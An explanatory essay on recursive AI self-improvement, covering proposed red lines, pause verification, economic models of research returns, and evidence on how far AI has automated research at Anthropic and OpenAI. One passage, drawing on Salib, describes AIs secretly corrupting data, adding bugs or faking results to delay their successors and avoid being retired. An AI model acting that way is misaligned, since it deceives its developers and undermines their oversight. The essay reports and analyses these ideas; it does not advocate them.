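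The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI that can replicate or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so a developer couldn't avoid the rule by renaming a successor. The other red lines concern seeking power, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, and deceiving designers or regulators about any of these.

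The word "assistance" makes the rule stricter than a requirement for approval alone, under which a fully automated laboratory could run with only a manager's weekly authorisation. Because the rule also requires assistance, people have to do some of the work, which rules out recursive self-improvement in the strict sense.

But the statement doesn't specify how much assistance. If people did 1% of the work, Amdahl's law would still allow research to go up to a hundred times as fast. A developer could therefore follow the wording and still get nearly all of the speed-up that worried the signatories. The rule can also be read more strictly. It concerns what a system is *able* to do, so a model that could build its successor alone would break it even if nobody asked it to. That reading would restrict which models a company may train, and applying it would require a reliable test of the ability.

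The signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and to let countries into global markets only if their rules met a common standard. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. A later statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, also proposes an international body that could set standards for verifying that these requirements are met. The scientists' proposals are not legally binding, but governments could start from them if they wanted such a rule.

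### Anthropic's offer

In June 2026, in the same account that describes Claude's growing share of its research, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if systems for checking compliance existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Anthropic's reason for not pausing first is that the least cautious developers might catch up. It accepts that one company could pause immediately, but thinks this would mostly change who leads. A more effective pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

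In Chalmers's terms, Anthropic presents itself as having the motivation but lacking the circumstances. Outsiders can't test this while the circumstances are missing, and Anthropic gives up very little by making an offer that nobody can take up. "We expect that we would" is also weaker than a promise. But Anthropic also said it would help develop ways to verify a pause, and people can check whether it does.

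In the meantime, the offer leaves Anthropic free to keep building what it warns about, and the company reports that it is handing more and more of AI development to AI. Whether it should stop anyway depends on what stopping alone would achieve. A pause would gain little time if Anthropic is right that a rival would take its place, but it might achieve much more if the leading company's example persuaded regulators or other companies to act. Nobody has tried this, so there is little evidence either way.

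A joint slowdown could also conflict with competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output. Customers who pay for a chatbot could argue that delaying the next one harms them. Pausing alone is easiest to defend in court because it involves no agreement with competitors, but it also puts the company at the greatest disadvantage in the market.

### Why a pause is hard to check

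Anthropic compares the problem with arms control. Inspectors can look for missile silos, but a training run is much easier to hide, and the chips and electricity it uses have many other uses. Countries have built inspection systems for complicated technologies before, such as under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but Anthropic points out that the systems and the trust behind them took decades to build.

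A ban on AI-run research would probably be harder to check than a ban on large training runs. A large training run ties up many chips for months, but an AI that does research can run on the same chips, in the same data centre, as an AI that answers customers' questions, so the two look alike from outside. An inspector would need to know what the AI was working on, which means reading the company's most valuable secrets. The results of the research, such as a faster kernel or a better training method, may also fit in a short file.

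The inspector would also need to know which work a pause covers. Christiano's and Drexler's accounts are a problem for supporters of a pause because they don't offer a boundary that a rule could use. An engineer who asks a model to find a bug in training code is using AI to improve AI, and few people would want to ban that. A thousand agents that look for bugs, fix them and test the results all night are doing more of the same thing. A treaty could limit the compute used for such work, but companies would argue about which work to include.

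The temptation to cheat on a pause grows with the strength of the self-improvement loop, because a lead in time is worth more when progress is faster. If software efficiency doubled every two months, a company that secretly carried on through a one-year pause would end it with software 64 times as efficient as that of a company that stopped. A pause would therefore be hardest to maintain when self-improvement is fast, which is also when people have the most reason to want one.

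The more a company could gain by cheating on a pause, the more reliable inspections have to be. Suppose two companies each value a joint pause at 10 and an open race at 4. Cheating in secret while the other company pauses is worth 12, but if the other company finds out early, it starts racing too and the cheater gets only 4. If the probability of early discovery is *q*, cheating is worth 12(1 − *q*) + 4*q* on average, which is less than 10 when *q* is above 25%. An inspection system could therefore miss most cheating and still deter it. But if a secret lead is worth 50, the chance of early discovery has to be above about 87%.

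This assumes that each company would want to cheat if it could get away with it. A footnote in Salib's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) suggests that this may be wrong. A company that believes the technology could kill everyone might prefer a joint pause even to a secret lead, and race only because it expects others to. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Suppose, in the example, that cheating is worth 8 because of the danger, and that pausing while the other company races is worth 0. A company then does best to pause if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. Verification would matter mainly as reassurance, and the companies would need much less policing. The teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model cannot choose to pause, only how careful to be.

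### An AI that declines

Salib's main argument concerns a different kind of reluctance. He is a law professor at the University of Houston, and he thinks that an AI able to improve itself would often have good reason not to. People worry about an AI more capable than themselves because its goals may differ from theirs, because nobody knows how to control those goals reliably, and because almost any goal is easier to reach with more power. All of this, he argues, applies equally to an AI that is considering whether to build a more capable one. (He writes of what AIs "fear" and "want", but means only that they would act as if they did.)

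An AI that tries to give its successor the same goal may fail, and Salib explains why with the example of an AI that people have trained to make paper clips. It earned its rewards by bending metal, so it has come to value bending metal, which is close to what its makers intended but not the same. It now trains a more capable AI with the same reward. The new AI discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor is an improvement by the measure used in training, but it is a disaster for the first AI because all the metal now goes to a machine that doesn't bend it.

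Something like this happens in real systems. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce, and it learned to collect every key. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need and only then opened the last chest.

Exact copies would not necessarily be safer. An AI whose goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself would compete with its copy, which would have the same goal for itself. Faster hardware carries less risk, but an AI that wanted a lot of it might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice.

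Whether an AI holds back then depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: understanding the risk, improving AI, and making a successor share its goals. Salib expects them to arrive in that order, from easiest to hardest. Most people understand the risk well enough to follow a film about dangerous machines, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody yet knows how to make an AI share someone's goals. In 2024, GPT-4 could already explain the risk but was not very good at machine-learning research. Salib therefore predicts that, "at least if the AIs have any say", progress will level off for a while at roughly human ability.

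Much depends on that condition. Salib is answering people like Omohundro and Bostrom, who thought an AI would seek to improve itself because greater ability helps with nearly any goal. His argument is a good reply to them, but it has much less force against a company that has decided to build a better model. Salib notes that people could push AI to superhuman levels directly, or use narrow AI tools that have no conception of their own goals. A system that only searches for faster ways to multiply numbers, for example, has no preferences about what the next model will value. If a more general model refused to work on its successor, the company could use another model, train the first one not to refuse, or divide the project into pieces of the kind Drexler describes.

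If a developer let its AI agents choose the direction of research, the agents could choose to stop it. Anthropic mentions a hopeful case in which models that can't make their successors safe are wise enough to halt development.

An AI that was given no say over self-improvement might also try to delay it. Salib imagines AIs that corrupt a research team's data, add bugs to its code or produce illusory results that lead to dead ends. They would have an extra motive, because people usually stop running an old model once they have a better one. Good anticipated this motive in his story about a machine that was afraid of losing its job. The developer would see its experiments fail one after another, and might well conclude that the research had become harder.

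## How much is gained by improving the AI before using it

A developer that sets its AI to work on improving itself gives up, for a while, whatever the AI could have earned or discovered elsewhere. This is worthwhile only if the AI improves fast enough and the developer has enough time left to use the better version. A toy model shows how fast and how much time. (It is an original illustration and does not come from the literature.)

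### A toy model of the choice

Suppose an AI can do one unit of useful work a year. While it works on itself it earns nothing, but the amount it could do grows at a rate g. After s years it switches to useful work, stops improving, and carries on until a deadline T years from the start. In total it produces

e<sup>gs</sup> × (T − s)

units. At any moment, improving for a little longer raises all later output at the rate g, but uses up some of the T − s years that remain. The two effects balance when 1/g years are left, so the best plan is to improve until then and apply the AI afterwards. If the deadline is closer than 1/g years to begin with, the AI should start useful work at once. With a deadline three years away, the results are:

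| g (per year) | Growth in one year of improvement | Best time to switch | Total output | Output if applied at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | At once | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | After 1 year | 3.3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.7 times | After 2 years | 7.4 | 3 |
| 2 | 7.4 times | After 2.5 years | 74 | 3 |

The gain depends heavily on g. If g is 0.5, the developer goes without income for a year and ends up only 10% ahead, which few companies would think worthwhile. If g is 2, a developer that applied the AI immediately would give up almost all of what it could have produced.

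The more a developer prefers income now to income later, the earlier it should switch. Suppose it values income a year from now at 61% of the same income today, a discount rate of 0.5. If g is 1, it should then improve the AI for about 19 months instead of 24. A constant risk that the company fails before it can sell anything has the same effect. If the discount rate is as high as g, the developer should never improve the AI first, no matter how far away the deadline is.

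A developer that needs revenue from the start can still gain from improving its AI, but much less. Suppose the AI has to spend half its time on paid work from the first day. Its abilities then grow half as fast. With g at 1, the best time to move it entirely to paid work is still after two years, but the total falls from 7.4 units to 4.4, including what it earned during those two years.

### The returns to research effort

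The toy model assumes that g stays the same however good the AI becomes. Research rarely works like that, because people make the easy discoveries first. Economists usually describe this with a formula that goes back to a 1995 growth model by Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = c × R<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

Here A is the level of software, which researchers often measure by how little compute it takes to train a model of a given ability. R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time, and is normally below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as software improves.

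The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β. For software to keep growing at a steady rate, research effort has to double each time software doubles r times. If r is 2, for instance, one doubling of effort sustains two doublings of software.

This changes once AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>. If r is above 1, each doubling of software efficiency provides more than enough extra research for the next doubling, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows, even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

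Ho and Whitfill (2025) give the most direct estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They studied computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. They used the number of papers in each field as a proxy for research effort and compared its growth with existing estimates of how fast the field's software had improved. Chan and colleagues report Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r as between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate is highest for language models, the only field whose 90% credible interval (1.07 to 3.21) lies entirely above 1. The other two intervals (0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71) extend below 1, so they are consistent with either an explosion or a fizzle.

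The number of papers is a poor measure of research effort. Language models, for example, use a design feature called residual connections, which draws heavily on computer vision research, so counting only papers on language misses some of the work behind them. The separate exponents also look wrong. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6. Ho and Whitfill admit that this is unrealistic and hope that the ratio of the exponents is more reliable than the exponents themselves.

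Another estimate measures research effort by OpenAI's staff and compute. Each year from late 2022, its staff grew by a factor of about 2.3 and its compute by about 3.7, while the efficiency of language model training improved about threefold. Weighting staff and compute by their shares of research spending, of which compute made up roughly two-thirds, gives an r of about 0.96. This is just below the threshold, whereas measuring effort by counting papers gives a value well above it.

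### How quickly progress could speed up

Chan and colleagues used the averages from the paper-based estimates, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, to work out what would happen after full automation. The growth rate is then proportional to A<sup>0.39</sup>, so each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is about the current pace. The pace is ten times as fast after eight and a half doublings. Nine doublings take

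4.5 × (1 − 0.76<sup>9</sup>) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months,

or about a year and a half. By then a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The assumption that progress starts at today's pace is cautious, because replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones would probably speed it up from the first day. The other assumptions are more generous: that AI does all the research, that r stays the same while software becomes hundreds of times more efficient, and that neither compute nor data limits progress. The answer is also very sensitive to r. If λ were lower, so that r was exactly 1, the same nine doublings would take a little over three years, and if r were 0.5, they would take almost 20.

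An r below 1 rules out a software-driven intelligence explosion under full automation, but improving the AI first can still be worthwhile. In the toy model, if g starts at 2 a year and falls as software improves, with λ at 0.5 and β at 1, the developer should spend the first 20 months of the three years improving the AI. It then ends up with 9.5 units, instead of the 3 it would get without any improvement. Whether to improve first depends on how fast the AI gets better over the next year or two, and r mainly affects how long that improvement continues.

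To decide whether to improve the AI first, a developer needs to know how much the AI's own work would add to software progress. Software today improves at a rate of about 1.8 a year, doubling every 4.5 months, but most of that progress has come from human researchers with a fast-growing supply of chips. Much of it would continue if the AI only served customers, so the full rate overstates the gain from improving the AI first.

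The exponent λ also affects how a company should divide its chips. In the toy model, a single AI switches completely from one kind of work to the other, and dividing its time never helps. A real developer runs many copies, and the software they improve goes onto all of its chips, including those that serve customers. If λ is 0.5, a quarter of the AI researchers make half as much progress as all of them would. It then makes sense to start research early with a modest share of the chips and use the rest to earn money. A developer that believes in recursive self-improvement could therefore give most of its chips to paid work for years.

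### Whether compute holds research back

AI researchers need chips for their experiments as well as to run themselves, so a shortage of chips could hold up even a vastly larger workforce. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and compute. A standard formula for the two combined is

research effort = (½K<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + ½L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

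where K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and both have equal weight. Start with K and L at 1, so that research effort is also 1, and then let L grow without limit. If σ is 0.7, the exponent on L is −0.43, so the term with L in it shrinks to nothing. What remains is

(½)<sup>0.7/(−0.3)</sup> = 2<sup>2.33</sup> ≈ 5.

Unlimited free researchers would therefore raise research effort only about fivefold. That would be a big gain for any company, but it would happen once and would not compound.

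The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, works through the case in the third row. A modest increase in σ, from 0.7 to 0.9, would turn a useful speed-up into one that looks like an explosion for a long time.

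Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The price of compute fell sharply relative to researchers' pay. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. They did, and the resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which would mean no ceiling.

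But small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at the largest scale, so Whitfill and Wu also measured compute by how many experiments near the scale of a frontier training run it could run. This gave an estimate for σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but not statistically different from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without running more large experiments would achieve nothing.

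The two results are based on the same purchases, but they differ because one measures a price that fell and the other a price that rose. A unit of raw compute became much cheaper, yet companies spent a larger share of their money on it, which suggests that they were using it in place of people. A frontier-scale experiment became more expensive, and its price rose faster than wages, because frontier models grew so quickly. If companies spent a larger share on something that was becoming more expensive, they probably couldn't do without it.

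We can't tell which result is right from only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they relied on a press report on OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. This assumption holds the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, which they recognise as a serious weakness of the second result. The first result is not very secure either. When they calculated compute prices another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That is below 1, but with equal weights it would still allow research effort to rise about 300-fold.

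Even without a ceiling, scarce compute can stop the explosion. Ho and Whitfill consider the intermediate case, where σ is exactly 1. More labour always helps in this case, but if compute accounts for two-thirds of the contribution to research and labour for only a third, r has to be divided by three. Their estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then fall to roughly 0.4 to 0.6. This may be the most damaging objection to the optimistic figures, because it doesn't depend on an extreme assumption about σ.

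Better software can also let a company run more experiments, provided researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size. If a training run needs half the compute, the company can run twice as many on the same chips, so both inputs to research grow. The number of experiments doesn't grow if they have to keep pace with the frontier model, because the same software advance makes that model more capable, and a test at its scale uses as many chips as before.

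Some evidence supports the less hopeful possibility. According to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Chan and colleagues mention the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains at high compute but relatively small ones at low compute. If past software progress depended on growing training runs, estimates of r from those years will be too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips.

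On the other hand, researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were working with large runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a company short of compute would look for ways to get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

### Data and training time

A developer could also run out of training data. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Models can generate their own training data for programming and much of AI research, but for medicine or law they may have to wait for data that only people or laboratories can supply. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If so, better filtering of existing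 text may bring only a one-time gain, whereas AI could keep building new training tasks.

Training also takes time. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software eventually becomes twice as good every two weeks. If every improvement had to wait for a new three-month training run, each run would have to make the software about a hundred times better to keep pace. In their scenario, developers must therefore shorten the runs or get most of the improvement without them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that algorithmic advances have made training runs more efficient in the past. A developer could use such gains to shorten a run instead of training a larger model, but it would give up some capability in each round.

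The philosopher Toby Ord has examined this limit in most detail, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He calls the time taken by one round of the loop the generation time. Many models of self-improvement predict that with r above 1, software reaches an infinite level at a definite date. Nobody expects this literally, but the prediction affects how sudden the last stages look. Ord shows that it disappears if the generation time has a minimum, because only a finite number of rounds can fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

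He illustrates the exception with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This works only because the time per doubling shrinks towards zero, which won't happen with real chip factories and training runs.

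Ord thinks it more likely that progress will accelerate while machines take over research from people, settle into a very fast exponential once the generation time stops falling, and later level off. He doesn't find this reassuring, because research that went ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into each year, even without an explosion in the mathematical sense.

The developer also has to wait at least one generation time before it can use an improved model. A company that needs a result in two months gains nothing from an improvement that takes three, even if the improved model would be 50 times better.

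In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Jones's formula implies that enough researchers can produce any amount of progress in five minutes, which can't be right because some discoveries build on others and experiments take time. In the version of Trammell's model that Ho and Whitfill describe, the current level of software limits how much progress additional researchers can bring. This is more realistic but harder to estimate, because no field has ever increased its research staff a thousandfold in a year.

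### More researchers and better researchers

Most of these models treat a better AI as equivalent to more researchers of the same ability. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that this would mean enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research a unit of compute can do on tasks AI has mastered, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

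An explosion needs both the AI's efficiency and its capability to grow fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the company gets ever more AI labour for the same tasks, but people still have to do the remaining tasks, which slows progress. Improving only capability spreads the same AI labour over more tasks, leaving less for each.

Tadepalli's model allows larger gains from partial automation than Amdahl's law, which limits the speedup to tenfold when 90% of research is automated. The model assumes that plentiful work on some tasks can partly make up for scarce work on others. With the paper's elasticity of 0.61 and unlimited AI labour on nine-tenths of the tasks, people who concentrate on the remaining tenth could support about 370 times as much research as before. This is why the model allows an explosion even though AI never takes over every task.

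Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of progress, and both have to be above 1 for an explosion. The estimate is 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, but only 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that varied all the uncertain figures, an explosion occurred 49% of the time. That figure would presumably be lower if the model included shortages of compute for training and experiments, but it covers only the compute that runs AI researchers. Tadepalli's most useful result is that efficiency progress is important to measure. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress ended in an explosion, but 85% of those with the fastest fifth did.

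Cunningham and colleagues ask whether an AI that gets better at AI research also gets better at anything else. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones, for instance because AI can test faster training code by running it but can't check a business strategy that way.

The argument for improving the AI first assumes that a better AI is better at every later use. If the improvement is narrow, the developer may wait a year and find that its model is far better at writing kernels but hardly better at designing drugs. In the toy model, g should then be the growth in the AI's ability at the later task, which may be much lower than the growth in its ability at AI research.

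Progress may also come in spurts. If a kernel already runs at half the maximum speed the chip allows, research can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test on NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. AI agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, much sooner than the returns to human labour did. A developer with an AI like that would gain quickly from using it to improve AI, and would then have a reason to put it to other work.

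### The strength of the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues also worked out how strong the loop has to be before progress accelerates without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities:

1. How much software improves for each 1% of extra research effort. They estimate 1%, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
2. How much research effort rises when models become more capable.
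3. How much more capable models become when software improves. They take this from the effect of training compute on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and get a value of 6.5.

The product has to be more than 1, so the second quantity has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if the newer model had made its research 15% more productive than the older one did. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the increase at 9% per point for recent models. They think this estimate is probably too high, but that the increase per point is rising.

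The threshold is only as reliable as the first estimate, so even this apparently clear shortfall is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. With that estimate, the first quantity is about 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. The conclusion can change depending on which of the two published growth rates is used, so it is not very reliable.

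These calculations hold the number of chips constant, which is unrealistic over several years because better AI brings in revenue that buys chips and data. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) developed the general theory of such connected feedback loops, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. The theory uses a table of how strongly growth in each input responds to every other input. Progress accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, a single number that combines these responses, is above 1.

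Two connected loops can make growth accelerate even if growth would slow in each loop alone. Suppose 1% more software raises the pace of software progress by 0.8% and the pace at which the company adds chips by 0.3%, while 1% more chips raises the pace of adding chips by 0.8% and the pace of software progress by 0.3%. Growth in either loop alone would slow, because 0.8 is below 1. But if software and chips both rise by 1%, the pace of each rises by 0.8% + 0.3% = 1.1%, and growth accelerates. Chan and colleagues report that Davidson and his co-authors also find that rapid automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

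Paid work is therefore one way the AI improves, but each cycle of the revenue loop takes much longer than a cycle of the software loop. The revenue loop helps over years, and is of little use to a developer that expects the software loop to finish in 17 months.

### An experiment to measure r

Historical data can't separate the contributions of researchers and compute, because developers increased both at once. Ho and Whitfill want experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much software progress they make. Cunningham and colleagues propose varying both labour and compute, and suggest using AI agents in place of people to reduce the cost.

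A developer could measure r itself by giving teams of agents the same training code and the same compute for experiments, but different amounts of AI labour. If teams with ten times as much labour improve the software three times as fast, λ is about 0.48 over that range, with the effect of scarce compute already included. The developer would then repeat the test with code that is twice as efficient. If a team of the original size now makes progress at 70% of its earlier pace, β is about 0.51, and r is about 0.93. Giving other teams more compute with the same labour would help to measure σ.

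The second round has to use new improvements. If the developer started some teams with code from several years ago to save time, the agents would probably know from their training what people discovered next. The developer would also need to check the winning changes in a few large training runs, since a gain that disappears at frontier scale shouldn't count. That makes the experiment expensive, and only a handful of companies could do it properly. A much cheaper substitute, which Cunningham and colleagues also mention, is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be guesses, but by people who decide how to spend real budgets on researchers and compute.

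Even a good experiment would measure r only for the software and the number of researchers it covered. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no measurement over a limited range can prove or rule out a later explosion. A developer deciding whether to improve its AI before using it faces an easier question, because it needs to know only how much faster its software would improve over the next year or two if AI did more of the research.

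## How far AI has taken over AI research

The case for improving AI first depends on AI being able to take over AI research early. By late 2026 there was plenty of evidence on whether it could. Frontier developers report that AI writes most of their code and that their researchers get several times as much done. But when outside researchers gave AI agents whole research projects, the agents did badly. Both can be true, because writing code, running experiments and making progress are different things, and most of the figures measure only one of them.

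Nearly all the evidence from inside the companies is evidence they chose to publish. Toner and colleagues describe these releases as patchy and voluntary, and outsiders can check few of the numbers.

### Code and output at Anthropic

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic gave these figures in its June account of how it uses Claude. It considers 80% a conservative estimate, since it can't trace every line to its author and programs generate some of the remaining lines. But the figure measures only who typed the code, and an engineer may have told Claude exactly what to type.

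In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code also did jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one type of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of work, because it would not have assigned anyone to do them.

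A poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams in March avoided this problem by covering projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey, criticised its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the answers were little evidence about the overall level of risk.

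According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research as a whole significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic's figures for 2026 therefore get smaller as the measure gets closer to actual progress, from eight times the code to perhaps four times the output and less than twice the speed.

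Anthropic reported in September that the share of work done with only high-level supervision had risen from 1% in March to 26% in August. This measure is more relevant to recursive self-improvement than the share of code, because it concerns how much direction people still have to give. But it depends on a judgment about what counts as high-level supervision, and people still supervised about three-quarters of the work more closely.

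### Fixed goals and judgement calls

Claude has improved most at tasks with a fixed measure of success. Anthropic tests how much each new model can speed up the same piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement, and that the result doesn't mean real training runs go 52 times as fast. Comparing models is more informative, since they all started from the same code.

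Anthropic's agents also did well on the problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The method did not transfer cleanly to models at the scale Anthropic sells, so the agents only partly solved the problem Anthropic cares about.

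Testing whether a model can decide what to do next is harder. From its researchers' sessions with Claude between January and March 2026, Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's step was better. It chose the model's step 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

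This comparison favours the models, because Anthropic selected moments when the person's choice had room for improvement. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Together, the two results give a rough idea of how a model would do on an ordinary day. If researchers go astray in one decision out of ten, the model would have the better idea in about

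0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20% ≈ 24%

of cases. It would win half the time only if researchers were going wrong in more than two-thirds of their decisions. (This leaves out decisions that were neither good nor bad, and the 20% is not for Mythos Preview alone.) A model like this is useful as a second opinion, provided the researcher can tell when to listen to it. It is not yet ready to make the decisions by itself.

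### Agents at OpenAI

Much of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) is about how much work agents do. In mid-August, the company's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about three agents running beside each person through an eight-hour day. Before June, agents had worked fewer total workdays than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000.

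These figures measure effort rather than results, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full workday to the count. OpenAI also found that the number of experiments per researcher who ran any reached a record in August, but its compute had also grown a lot, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to agents.

Some smaller signs are more convincing because nobody was trying to produce them. Researchers at OpenAI posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that received those requests instead. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for people with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. The agents evidently solve many of these problems, which saves researchers from waiting for help.

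OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty AI R&D tasks, which has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August. Writing code was the largest in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs have grown notably since. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output. This fits Toner and colleagues' ranking of the work, from engineering as the easiest to strategy as the hardest. But OpenAI measured output in tokens, and deciding the direction of a whole project can take far fewer tokens than writing a program, so agents could make such decisions and the data would hardly show it.

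OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A system that needs this much help is still useful, but it couldn't be trusted to work alone on a month-long project.

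At least one OpenAI model has improved another. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how Sol, given fairly loose instructions, carried out Luna's post-training, the later stage of training in which a model learns to be useful. But OpenAI judged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that no model in the GPT-5.6 family reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

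### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Amdahl's law explains how a company can write eight times as much code without going even twice as fast. In its general form, if a share *p* of the work goes *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Suppose a research project takes 20 days, and that AI then makes the coding eight times as fast and the analysis twice as fast. People have to check more code than before, so review takes longer:

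| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to try | 3 | 3 |
| Writing code | 8 | 1 |
| Reviewing code | 1 | 2 |
| Running experiments | 6 | 6 |
| Analysing results | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 13 |

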